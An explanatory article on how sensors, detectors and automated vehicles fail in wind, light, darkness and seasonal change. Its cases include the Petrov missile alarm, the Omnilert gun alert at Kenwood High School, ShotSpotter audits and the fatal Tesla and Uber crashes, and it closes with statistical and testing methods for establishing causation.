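Like fog, the sand deprived the camera of information, although the air was clear and the image may have been perfectly sharp. The helicopter had no other good way to measure its sideways speed. That was a reasonable design choice for the original mission of up to five test flights over flat, pebbly ground. By the 72nd flight, the operators were flying it far outside those conditions. They had good reason to take the risk, because the helicopter had already outlived its mission and nobody was underneath it. A delivery company that expanded its drones' territory from gravel and lawns to fresh snow would not have that justification.

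### Wind over Melbourne

Wind can bring down a drone even when its sensors work well. On 14 July 2023, an operator launched 500 drones for a light show over the harbour in Melbourne's Docklands district and lost more than 400 of them, many into the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the wind had exceeded what the drones could withstand, and that the pilot had not recognised this.

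A drone holds its position in wind by flying into it. If its top speed in still air is 10 m/s, a wind of 11 m/s carries it backwards at 1 m/s, however accurately it measures its position. Wind usually gets stronger with height. By a common rule of thumb, a wind of 8 m/s at 10 m above the ground is about 11 m/s at 100 m, so a pilot who feels a tolerable breeze at the launch site may be sending the drone into a wind it can't handle.

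The wind pushed the drones away from their planned positions, which also makes collisions likely in a tightly spaced formation. The operation relied on one person to notice that the wind had passed the limit. The drones were therefore operating outside their design domain, and better cameras or lidar would not have prevented the failure. A drone can estimate the wind from how far it has to tilt to stay in place, so a simple safeguard would have been to send a few up first and automatically cancel the launch if they had to tilt too far.

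## What happened when surveillance systems met shadows, darkness and seasonal change?

A surveillance system doesn't control a vehicle, so a false alarm causes harm only through how people respond. In September 1983, satellites misidentified sunlight on clouds as American nuclear missiles, and a Soviet officer chose to wait. In October 2025, police in Maryland pointed guns at a teenager after his bag of crisps set off a gun detector.

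### The missile alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow, reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and later four more. The warning came from Oko, a satellite network that detected launches by the infrared light of rocket exhaust. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false, and no missiles arrived.

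Sunlight also contains infrared, and it was still afternoon over the United States. The usual explanation is that a rare alignment of the sun, high clouds and the satellites' elongated orbits made reflected sunlight resemble rocket exhaust. The system's operators later corrected the error by cross-checking with a satellite in geostationary orbit, which stays above a fixed point on the equator. Clouds that reflect sunlight into one satellite's sensor are unlikely to do the same to one elsewhere, so the second satellite provided an independent check, as the landing switches did on Amazon's older drone.

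Most of this account comes from people's memories. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence units and was the first to hear Petrov's report, made the incident public in 1998. In interviews, Petrov recalled being reprimanded for not recording the incident in the military diary, so the most obvious contemporary record of his decision may never have existed. The two men's accounts agree on the false alarm and on Petrov's judgement, but sources differ on whether he notified his superiors afterwards. The public seems to know about the investigation that blamed sunlight only through later retellings.

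Many writers credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, but whether he did depends on what his superiors would have done if he had endorsed the warning. Soviet doctrine called for an immediate counter-attack on warning, and relations were very tense that month, so they might have launched one, but they might also have waited for confirmation.

Petrov later gave three reasons for his doubts: a real first strike would have involved hundreds of missiles, the satellite system was too new to trust, and ground radar had detected nothing after several minutes. The radar could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence at first. His strongest reason was that a five-missile attack was very unlikely to begin with. The same reasoning would have misled him if someone had launched five missiles by accident.

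### The gun alarm at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating Doritos. Omnilert Gun Detect, software that searches the school's camera footage for firearms, flagged him. Police officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the crisp bag, Allen told The Banner, a local news outlet.

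#### Was the light to blame?

Omnilert's spokesperson, Blake Mitchell, blamed the "peculiarity of the lighting", the bag's colours and the way Allen was holding it. The school system and the police gave no visual cause in their joint statement, and nobody seems to have mentioned a shadow.

In a report quoted by The Banner, Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education instead attributed the alarm to the position and angle of the student's hand. He was holding an unidentified item near hip or pocket level that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. This fits Allen's account that he put the bag in his pocket when he finished eating. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that the inspector general also named the object's reflective properties.

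Light was therefore probably a contributing factor, though a weaker one than Omnilert suggested. The sun had set about 40 minutes before the alarm, so any glint on the bag most likely came from lamps, which are normal outside a school in the evening. Omnilert also has an interest in blaming unusual light rather than a flaw in its software.

The image would help settle the matter, but Omnilert said its privacy policy prevented the company from sharing it. Mitchell maintained that most people would still think it showed a gun. Police showed the image to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips.

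#### What the reviewers did

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police and a county councillor, gives this timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police liaison officer review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
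| 7:23 p.m. | The first patrol officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Before 7:04, Omnilert's monitoring staff had also examined the image. They verified that it showed a possible gun and forwarded it within seconds. The school system's reviewers reached the opposite conclusion in about two minutes. Omnilert had also sent them a short video, which may have helped because movement can show that an object is soft or light when a single frame cannot.

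The police came because the principal, Kate Smith, did not notice the cancellation. She had opened the alert from a text message and paused the video to enlarge it. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone screen could make a user miss the cancellation message. Smith told investigators she noticed it only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police, who by then had cleared the grounds.

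By the time the alert reached patrol officers, it had become a report of an armed person. The report omitted the facts that software had made the identification and that three people had already rejected it.

Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them from the police department. If each recipient had a 2% chance of missing a cancellation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would miss it would be 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. With three recipients, it would be about 6%. Sending an alert to more people makes it less likely that everyone overlooks a real gun, but more likely that someone misses the cancellation of a false alarm.

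Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert's alerts only to its security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs school security there, told The Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that the district had had no false positives. He also described alerts about pupils with toy weapons, which he presumably counts as correct detections but another district might call false alarms.

#### What followed

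A month later, Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had detained him, according to his grandfather, Lamont Davis. The school system retrained administrators and police in November 2025. The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, move staff from text messages to Omnilert's app and hold training twice a year.

GovTech's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reports that the superintendent defended the use of the system. The police defended their response when they released body-camera footage, which WMAR covered in *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. Omnilert and the school system both said at first that the technology had worked as intended. That is right in the narrow sense that the software is meant to pass doubtful images to people. But the whole arrangement is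 meant to send police only when there is a weapon, and they handcuffed a boy who had none.

Davis suspected racial bias. The inspector general found none, reasoning that the software analyzes moving objects and does not use race. That argument is weak, because software can make more errors about one group even if it does not use race. Comparing error rates between groups would be a better test.

Allen and three other students sued on 17 November 2026, according to *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee, the civil rights organisation that represents them. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials. The students want damages and a ban on such detectors in the county's schools until there are adequate procedures for verifying and cancelling alerts.

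Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), a summary of press coverage, reports that an Omnilert spokesperson said the company was "truly sorry for the fear" the students and their families had experienced. According to the complaint, the school still uses the system.

A few weeks after the Kenwood alarm, another Omnilert alert sent police to Parkville High School in the same county. Officers relocated students and searched the building but found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. The police did not say what triggered the alert, so it cannot count as a failure caused by light.

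### Gunshot detectors in New York

Acoustic detectors face a similar problem with sound. ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to detect and locate gunfire, has to distinguish gunshots from fireworks, which are common in cities in summer. Unlike most surveillance systems, it has undergone an official audit with counts, in New York.

The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024) reports that only 13% of alerts matched confirmed shootings. The monthly share ranged from 8% to 20% over the several months audited in 2022 and 2023. In June 2023, police responded to 940 alerts, of which 13% matched confirmed shootings, according to The Independent. Officers spent nearly 430 hours on the other 820 or so, as Joseph and Carrion (2024) reported, or roughly half an hour each.

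An unconfirmed alert may still have been real gunfire. Somebody may fire into the air and leave before the police arrive, and officers may not find the cartridge cases in the dark. The 87% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of false alarms. ShotSpotter's owner also objected that the audit had used the wrong metrics, according to Smart Cities Dive.

There is less evidence that fireworks cause the system's false alerts than that the false alerts occur. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* mentions fireworks as an example given by critics, and Comptroller Brad Lander later spoke of car backfires and other loud noises. Neither gives the number of alerts caused by any particular sound. Fireworks are a plausible cause of many false alerts, but the published percentages cannot show how many.

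The New York City Comptroller's office also criticised the contract in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, arguing that its terms encourage the company to over-report and impose no penalty for false alerts. A supplier that loses more from a missed shooting than from a needless police visit has good commercial reasons to set a low threshold for alerts. The number of false alarms then depends partly on the contract, as well as on the microphones and city noise.

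### Why false alarms dominate

According to the inspector general's figures for Baltimore County, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts it passed on to the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. At those rates, fewer than 4 of every 10,000 flagged objects required a call to the police.

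In their lawsuit, the students describe more than 99% of the alerts as false positives. Matthews notes that the inspector general's finding was narrower, because some of the alerts that didn't involve real threats were for replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Still, only a tiny proportion of the alerts involved real threats, and even an extremely accurate detector could produce such a record.

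Suppose that real guns are visible to the cameras G times a year, that the detector catches a fraction s of them, and that it raises a false alarm on a fraction f of N harmless views. The share of alarms that are real is

s · G / (s · G + f · N).

Baltimore County's schools have more than 7,000 cameras connected to the system. The other figures below are invented, but they favor the detector. If each camera records 1,000 separate views of a person on each of 180 school days, the total is 1.26 billion views a year. If the detector makes only one error per million harmless views and catches 90% of the guns in a year when five are visible, it raises 4.5 true alarms and 1,260 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 280 is real.

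Catching every gun would improve that ratio only slightly, to 1 in 253, while halving the false alarm rate would improve it to 1 in 141. When real threats are so rare, how far an alarm can be trusted depends almost entirely on how often the system mistakes harmless scenes, such as tricks of the light, for threats.

Conditions that last a short time can cause a large share of a system's errors. If cameras run for ten hours a day and false alarms are ten times as frequent during one hour of dusk as during the other nine, that hour produces 10 of every 19 false alarms. A daily average would hide this.

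The rarity of guns also affects what a confidence score means. According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that the object at Kenwood was a firearm. If the developer had calibrated that score on a set of images, half of which showed guns, a gun would be nine times as likely as another object to receive it. But if only 1 in 10,000 comparable objects outside a school is a gun, the probability that an object with that score is a gun is still only about 0.09%. Petrov made roughly this adjustment when he weighed the satellites' report against the chance of a five-missile attack.

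Human reviewers can filter out the many false alerts that come from looking for something rare, but someone who has cancelled several hundred in a row may also cancel a real one. Reviewers who look at the same ambiguous frame as the software may also make the same mistake, as Omnilert's staff did at Kenwood. A second camera or a call to someone at the scene provides new information that another look at the same frame may not.

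Raising the software's threshold would send reviewers many fewer false alarms, but the software would miss more guns. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante. Omnilert's detector was running at the school that day but issued no alert before the shooting began, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*. Omnilert said the gunman was not close enough to the cameras for an accurate reading.

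An injured survivor has sued the company, arguing among other things that it did not adequately disclose the limits that lighting, distance and camera placement impose. No investigator has blamed the lighting for the missed gun. Still, the case shows why a maker might tolerate many false alarms. Surveillance systems as a whole produce far more false alarms than missed attacks, but one missed attack can do much more harm than most false alarms.

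The Standing General Order covers vehicles, not school cameras, so the counts from Baltimore County are public because complaints prompted the inspector general to investigate.

### Fixed cameras through the year

The calculation above uses a single false-alarm rate for the whole year, but the scene an outdoor camera records changes with the seasons. Outside Kenwood, the sun sets at about 7:30 p.m. in early September and at about 6:20 p.m. on 20 October. Students waiting for a lift at seven o'clock are therefore in daylight at the start of term and in the dark a few weeks later, so the same camera running the same software receives quite different images.

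Shadows also change with the seasons. At Baltimore's latitude, the midday sun stands about 74 degrees above the horizon in late June and 27 degrees in late December. A person 1.7 m tall casts a midday shadow of about half a metre in June and more than 3 m in December. A simple intruder alarm compares each frame with a stored picture of the empty scene and reacts when enough pixels change. In winter the shadow alone may change as many pixels as the person does, so somebody walking outside a fence could trigger an alarm meant for the area inside it. Raising the pixel threshold would prevent that in December, but the alarm might then miss a real intruder in June.

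This is a gradual distribution shift, which researchers often call concept drift. It also affects thermal cameras, because background temperatures change with the season and time of day.

Drift is hard to study, even though many cameras watch the same spot for years. *Concept Drift Challenge in Multimedia Anomaly Detection* (2022) explains that operators normally delete surveillance footage periodically because it takes up too much storage. The few collections that follow a single scene, such as recordings of a subway entrance and exit, were not made to study drift.

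The paper therefore used images of television characters who grow up on screen, including Jake Harper, from a series that ran for 12 broadcast seasons, and Debbie Gallagher, from one that ran for 11. The images can show how well a face recognition system handles ageing, which matters when the reference photograph is old, but not how snow, leaves or low sun affect it.

*Concept Drift and Long-Tailed Distribution in Fine-Grained Visual Categorization* (2023) comes closer to the seasonal problem. Its dataset, CDLT, contains photographs taken in 38 Chinese cities over 47 consecutive months, across seasons and times of day. The researchers collected the images in the real world instead of from websites, and four experts or experienced practitioners checked those in each narrow class of object.

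The project's main advantage is its length. If a detector gets worse from June to December of a single year, the cause may be winter light or a lens that is slowly getting dirty. Over almost four years, seasonal errors should rise and fall with each winter, while errors caused by dirt should keep growing until somebody cleans the lens.

However, CDLT tests classification across many places, while a fixed camera stays in one. If the dataset's winter and summer pictures came from different cities, a drop in accuracy could reflect the change of city rather than the season. The dataset also contains no alarms that somebody had to answer. To find out how many more false alarms a school's cameras raise in December than in June, researchers would need the footage from those cameras, or at least a dated log of every alert and what the reviewers found.

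## How can one tell that the condition caused the failure?

Glare, rain or darkness can be present at a failure without having caused it. A condition is a cause if the failure would not have happened without it, everything else being the same. Nobody can observe this directly, because each failure happens only once. Investigators of two early and widely reported crashes found that other causes mattered more than light, which had looked like the obvious explanation.

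### The white trailer in Florida

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove under the side of a lorry trailer near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. The lorry was turning left across the highway. Brown was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system that predates FSD.

On 30 June, Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky", according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Tesla also mentioned the trailer's height in the statement, which is quoted in Jalopnik's *The First Fatal Crash In A Self-Driving Car Has Happened*. Fortune (2016) compared the crash with another recent Autopilot incident and suggested that the system might have a very specific weakness.

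The NTSB found little to support the explanation about the sky. Its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), describes a clear day with the sun high and behind the car. A witness driving behind the lorry said glare was not a problem. The two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to notice each other, but the car's records contain no sign that it ever detected the lorry.

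NHTSA (2017) explained that the car's automatic emergency braking required its camera and radar to agree. The camera software was trained to recognise vehicles from a large set of pictures of their rear ends, and the radar was designed for vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car. The system therefore could not handle a lorry crossing the road, whatever the light.

The sky may still have made the trailer harder to detect. The sunlit side of the trailer faced the car, so its white paint could have been about as bright as the sky behind it. Pictures from the car's camera might have resolved this, but the ones investigators recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event.

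The NTSB found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention due to overreliance on automation. Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip and detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

Another Tesla drove under a crossing trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, before sunrise on 1 March 2019. The NTSB reached almost the same conclusion about the cause as it had for the first crash. The comparison is imperfect because the second car had newer hardware and software, but it shows that this kind of crash can happen without a bright sky.

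### The pedestrian in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental automated system was driving, and a human operator was supposed to supervise it. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than it appears in the dashboard video. Darkness looks decisive in the video because the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact.

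Radar and lidar do not need daylight, and both had detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact. The car recorded what happened after they detected her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
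| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, but the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph and was about 110 m away when its radar first detected the pedestrian. If it had braked at 7 m/s² after a one-second delay, it could have stopped in about 48 m.

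The software did not use that distance because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept treating a walking woman as a new, stationary object. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause to prevent violent braking for false alarms. By the time the pause ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision, and it was not designed to brake hard just to soften the impact.

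The operator, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

Darkness may have played a small part. The driving system's forward camera also did not record the woman until about two seconds before the impact, and the software classified objects by combining camera, lidar and radar data. A daylight image might have made the classification steadier. But the system had detected her early enough to stop, so the main failure was in how it interpreted and used those detections.

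### What crash counts leave out

Large collections of crashes are not necessarily a better guide than disputed single cases. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,477 crashes of automated driving systems reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025. Of these, 80.64% happened in clear weather and 61.88% in daylight. Only 54 (3.66%) happened in rain and 43 (2.91%) at dawn or dusk.

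Li and colleagues used these records to predict how badly people were hurt, for which counts are a reasonable starting point. But the counts do not show that rain is safe or that clear weather is dangerous, since the cars may simply have done most of their driving in clear weather. To compare the risks, one needs the exposure, in this case the miles driven in each kind of weather:

rate ratio = (crashes in rain / miles in rain) ÷ (crashes in clear weather / miles in clear weather).

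There were 54 crashes in rain and 1,191 in clear weather. The table combines those real counts with three invented mileages.

| Miles in rain for every 100 in clear weather | Rate ratio | Crash rate in rain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | More than twice as high |
| 4.5 | 1.0 | The same |
| 8 | 0.57 | Almost half as high |

The same crashes can therefore make rain look dangerous, harmless or protective. Chance also affects the result, but with these counts the 95% margin is only about 30% either way. The unknown mileage matters far more, which is why the NTSB asked in 2017 for manufacturers to report the miles driven with such systems switched on.

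Many of the crashes also provide no evidence about the automated car's perception. Li and colleagues report that the car was stopped or parked in 54.30% of the crashes. If a human driver skids on a wet road and hits a stopped robotaxi, the database records a crash in rain, even if the robotaxi's sensors worked perfectly. A study of perception should leave out such crashes, unless the car had stopped in a dangerous place because of the weather.

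Finding patterns in crash records does not establish that a condition caused a failure. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) searches 2,380 crash records for circumstances that often occur together. Most of the crashes happened in daylight and clear weather, but so do most journeys without a crash. The paper itself links an August peak in crashes to heavy travel at the start of the school year, an explanation based on the amount of driving.

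### The odds at dawn and dusk

A matched study by Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding (2024) compared 2,100 accidents involving cars with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 accidents involving human-driven cars in similar circumstances. According to Jang's summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), automated cars did better in most situations, but their accidents were 5.25 times more frequent at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times more frequent in turns.

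These figures are odds ratios calculated from accidents, not crash rates per mile. To see how much that matters, suppose automated and human-driven cars each cover 9 million miles in daylight and 1 million at dawn or dusk.

| | Automated cars | Human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in daylight | 9 | 36 |
| Crashes at dawn or dusk | 3 | 6 |
| Crashes per million miles in daylight | 1 | 4 |
| Crashes per million miles at dawn or dusk | 3 | 6 |

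The odds ratio for dawn and dusk is (3/9) / (6/36) = 2, even though the automated cars crash half as often as the human drivers at that time of day. The ratio is above 1 because they crash only a quarter as often in daylight. An odds ratio of 5.25 could therefore mean that automated cars lose much of their advantage in low light without becoming more dangerous than people. It would still suggest that low light affects them more than it affects people, provided that both groups spread their driving over the day in the same way.

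If automated cars drove a larger share of their miles at dawn or dusk than people did, that would explain part of the result, but probably not all of it. If people drive 6% of their miles at those times, automated cars would have to drive about 25% of theirs then to produce an odds ratio of 5.25 with no difference in risk.

Inconsistent records are another possible explanation. Dusk has no sharp boundary, so a company filling in a federal form and a police officer at the roadside may describe the same light differently. When only 3% of crashes happen at dawn or dusk, wrongly recording another 3% of crashes under those conditions would double the count.

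The newer data also make the figure look too high. In the sample collected by Li and colleagues, 2.91% of crashes happened at dawn or dusk. For a simple, unmatched odds ratio of 5.25, the share among human drivers would have to be about 0.6%, or 1 crash in 175. That seems low, since twilight takes up nearly 4% of the day and often coincides with rush hour. This doesn't refute the figure, because matching can change an odds ratio and the earlier study also included driver-assistance cars. But anyone who wants to apply the figure to newer driverless fleets should first repeat the study with data from those fleets.

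Later papers tend to drop these qualifications. In *Applying MambaAttention, TabPFN, and TabTransformers to Classify SAE Automation Levels in Crashes*, Somvanshi, Tusti and colleagues (2025) write that an automated car's odds of being in a crash at dawn or dusk are 5.25 times higher than a human-driven car's. Most readers would take that as the risk of driving at dusk, which a comparison of accidents cannot measure.

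Jang's own study, from November 2026, compares the mix of crash types in 828 crashes of automated driving systems from 2021 to 2024 with the mix in a national sample of police-recorded crashes involving human drivers. Collisions in which one vehicle turned across another's path and single-vehicle crashes each made up a smaller share of the automated systems' crashes. Jang explains that this study and the 2024 one have designs that answer different questions, and does not try to reconcile their apparently conflicting findings about turns. The study adjusts for lighting in one analysis but reports no separate result for dusk, so it neither supports nor undermines the figure of 5.25.

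A counting rule can easily create a difference between driverless cars and human drivers. When Jang counted any crash with a towed vehicle as serious, reversing accidents made up a share of serious crashes 10.3 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The difference disappeared when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle. Operators often tow their own cars after even slight damage because the cars cannot resume automated driving.

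Some studies do have the mileage needed to compare crash rates. Jang cites a July 2026 analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. This figure averages over all weather, so it could hide a high crash rate in fog. For example, Waymo's cars could crash five times as often as human drivers in fog and still have a 68% lower rate overall, if 1% of the miles were in fog, the cars crashed 73% less often than human drivers in other weather, and the human crash rate was the same in all weather.

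### Bad weather changes who is driving

Operators make the risk of bad weather harder to measure when they withdraw their cars from it. Uber excluded heavy rain and snow from its tests in Tempe, and Waymo has paused its service before and during storms. This is sensible, but it means the miles recorded as "rain" are mostly in light rain.

Suppose an automated car would crash once per million miles in clear weather, twice in light rain and ten times in heavy rain. A fleet that stops for heavy rain will record twice as many crashes per mile in rain as in clear weather. If it kept driving and half of its rainy miles were in heavy rain, it would record six times as many. The lower figure is correct for the service as the company runs it, but it would understate the risk when a storm arrives faster than the company can react, as in Atlanta.

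Drivers of Level 2 cars can similarly hide the risk by switching the system off when the weather looks bad. The miles driven with the system on then come disproportionately from better conditions and from drivers who trust it more.

Human driving also varies with light and weather. Glare dazzles drivers, rain lengthens their stopping distances, and some nervous drivers stay at home. A fair comparison therefore needs human drivers on the same roads, at the same hours and in equally heavy rain. If the human figures include downpours that the robotaxis avoided, the robotaxis will look better than they are.

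To find out whether glare causes an automated car's crashes, one compares the same system's crash rate with and without glare. If glare triples that rate, it is causing crashes, even if it triples the rate for human drivers as well. The comparison with human drivers is also needed when deciding whether the car should be on the road in glare.

Cars that repeat a fixed route allow a cleaner comparison. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. With records of those trips, engineers could have counted how often the software changed its classification of a pedestrian by day and by night on the same streets, even if no car had ever crashed.

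### Tests that isolate the condition

The most direct test is to replay the recorded sensor data with the condition removed. Engineers first run the original recording through the same software to check that the failure recurs. They then change only the condition, for instance by replacing a washed-out image with one without glare, and run the edited recording.

They also need to repeat both runs with small variations, in case the failure depended on a chance detail. If the software misses a stationary car in 80 of 100 runs with glare and in 20 of 100 without, the probability that glare was necessary for the failure is about (80 − 20)/80, or 75%. This assumes that glare never helps the software detect the car.

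To remove a condition such as glare from a recording, engineers have to fill in what it hid, using footage from another camera or from a drive past the same spot in better light. Adding glare to a clear recording is easier, but it only shows that glare can cause such a failure, not that it did so in a particular crash. Artificial weather may also differ from real weather, as it did in the traffic sign tests described earlier.

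A replay also stops being valid once the software behaves differently than it did in the recording. If the car detects the obstacle earlier and brakes, the rest of the recording shows the scene from positions the car would never have reached. A simulator then has to generate the remaining seconds, and the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

Investigators need the system's recordings to tell whether the condition caused the failure. *SAVeD* (Zhai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2025) notes that written crash reports often omit the specific perception failure and the time left before the collision. In the Florida case, the NTSB had to rely on Tesla to retrieve and interpret the car's data. In Tempe, Uber gave investigators a playback of the sensor data, so much more is known about the final seconds.

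Investigators can also repeat the scene on a track. After the Florida crash, NHTSA tested a Tesla Model S and a comparable Mercedes with realistic artificial vehicles. Both cars avoided a collision in most tests in which they approached the target from behind, but neither responded effectively when the target crossed or turned across its path. The problem was therefore not unique to Tesla, and no manufacturer that NHTSA surveyed had designed its emergency braking for crossing traffic.

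The track tests strongly suggest that the lorry's direction was enough to make the system fail, but they do not show that the bright sky had no effect. To separate the two, NHTSA would have needed to test a target ahead and a crossing target, each against a bright sky and a dull one. If the cars had missed every crossing target and detected every target ahead, the sky would have been irrelevant. If they had sometimes detected the crossing target against the dull sky, light would have been a contributing cause.

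A third approach is to compare software versions in the same conditions. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, six months after the crash. According to the NTSB, the simulated car correctly classified the pedestrian at about 88 m, started to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. A car with those sensors could therefore have avoided the crash despite the darkness.

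That result needs some caution because Uber ran the simulation itself and its engineers already knew which crash the new software had to avoid. They had also improved classification and path prediction, so the simulation does not show which change mattered, though testing one change at a time would. Better software also does not prove that a condition was harmless, since the software may compensate for it. The same applies to Tesla's estimate that an update might have affected three of its nine crashes.

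A software update can also serve as an experiment on the road, especially if a company installs it on randomly chosen cars first. If the update improves only the handling of glare, crashes per mile in glare should fall in the updated cars compared with the others, while crashes per mile in clear conditions should stay about the same. If both rates fall equally, something else probably changed, such as the drivers or the routes.

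## Why did testing before release miss these conditions?

Developers test cars and drones in bad weather, but a condition that a large fleet meets every day may take up only a few hours of a test programme. Official tests add little coverage of such conditions, because most take place on dry roads in clear air. Rarity doesn't explain all the failures, because companies already knew about the conditions involved in several of those described above. In those cases, the tests seem to have left out either the latest software or the decision the system makes after detecting something.

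### Test miles in a rare condition

Suppose a developer drives a million test miles without a failure, and 0.5% of them, or 5,000 miles, are in fog. If the system fails with probability p on each foggy mile, the chance of no failure in n miles is

(1 − p)^n ≈ exp(−pn).

That chance drops to 5% when pn reaches ln 20, or about 3, which gives the 3/n rule applied earlier to Waymo's miles in snow. With 5,000 miles in fog, the developer can be 95% confident only that the system fails less than once per 1,667 miles there. For the full million miles, the bound is one failure per 333,000 miles, so a good overall result can hide weak evidence about fog.

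If the true rate is one failure per 100,000 foggy miles, the test programme has a 95% chance of seeing no failures. But if three million customers each drive 20 foggy miles a year with the system on, it will fail about 600 times a year. Few of those failures may end in a crash, but customers will encounter the problem long before test drivers would have.

The bound also is valid only if each mile is an independent trial. Five thousand miles driven on a few mornings in one valley are all in similar fog, so they provide much less evidence than the same distance driven in many places.

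Testing for rare conditions by driving more is slow. According to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate matches that of human drivers. If fog makes up 0.5% of driving, showing the same for fog alone would take 200 times as much driving, or tens of billions of kilometres. Sending cars to foggy places helps, but developers can't control how dense the fog is or when it forms. A software change can also make some of the earlier evidence obsolete.

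### Conditions in combination

A failure may occur only when several conditions combine. Testers might vary six factors: light, precipitation, fog or dust, road surface, speed and the type of obstacle. If each has four levels (for light, say, full daylight, low sun, dusk and darkness), there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Testing each one ten times, at 40 runs a day, would take almost three years. Some combinations never occur, such as a dust storm in heavy snow, but excluding them still leaves far too many to test.

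Pairwise testing, a common technique in software engineering, covers every pair of levels instead of every full combination. For example, low sun must appear at least once with a wet road and at least once with a stationary car. The six factors form 15 pairs, each with 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 240. A single test covers 15 of these, and about 20 well-chosen tests cover all 240. This works well when one or two factors are enough to cause a failure, as is often the case in software.

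Twenty tests are less useful for finding a failure like the one behind the Arizona crash, which involved low sun, highway speed and a stationary vehicle. Any three factors have 64 combinations, and 20 tests can include at most 20 of them. A car could therefore pass one test with a slow approach into the sun and another with a stationary vehicle at highway speed on a dull day, without facing all three conditions together. Covering every combination of three factors takes at least 64 tests, which is still practical.

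Other failures go undetected no matter how many factors the tests combine. Tests leave out any factor that nobody listed, such as standing water. A list of conditions also leaves out their order, which can matter because a lidar cover may still be wet after the rain has stopped. Testers can also miss intermittent failures if they run each combination only once, because a car that fails to detect the obstacle in one run out of ten has a 90% chance of passing.

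### How ISO 21448 deals with the unknown

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a system fault, sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer tries to reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the design and the unknown ones by finding them.

The procedure starts with a specification of the function and its design domain. Engineers then work out which kinds of behaviour would be dangerous, and search each part of the system for weaknesses and for conditions that could trigger them. They change the design or narrow the domain where necessary, test the known scenarios, and then look for unknown ones with methods such as long unscripted drives, random variations in simulation, and replays of recorded drives through new software. Before release, the developer must argue that the remaining risk meets a criterion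 set in advance. Monitoring continues after release because some unknown scenarios will remain.

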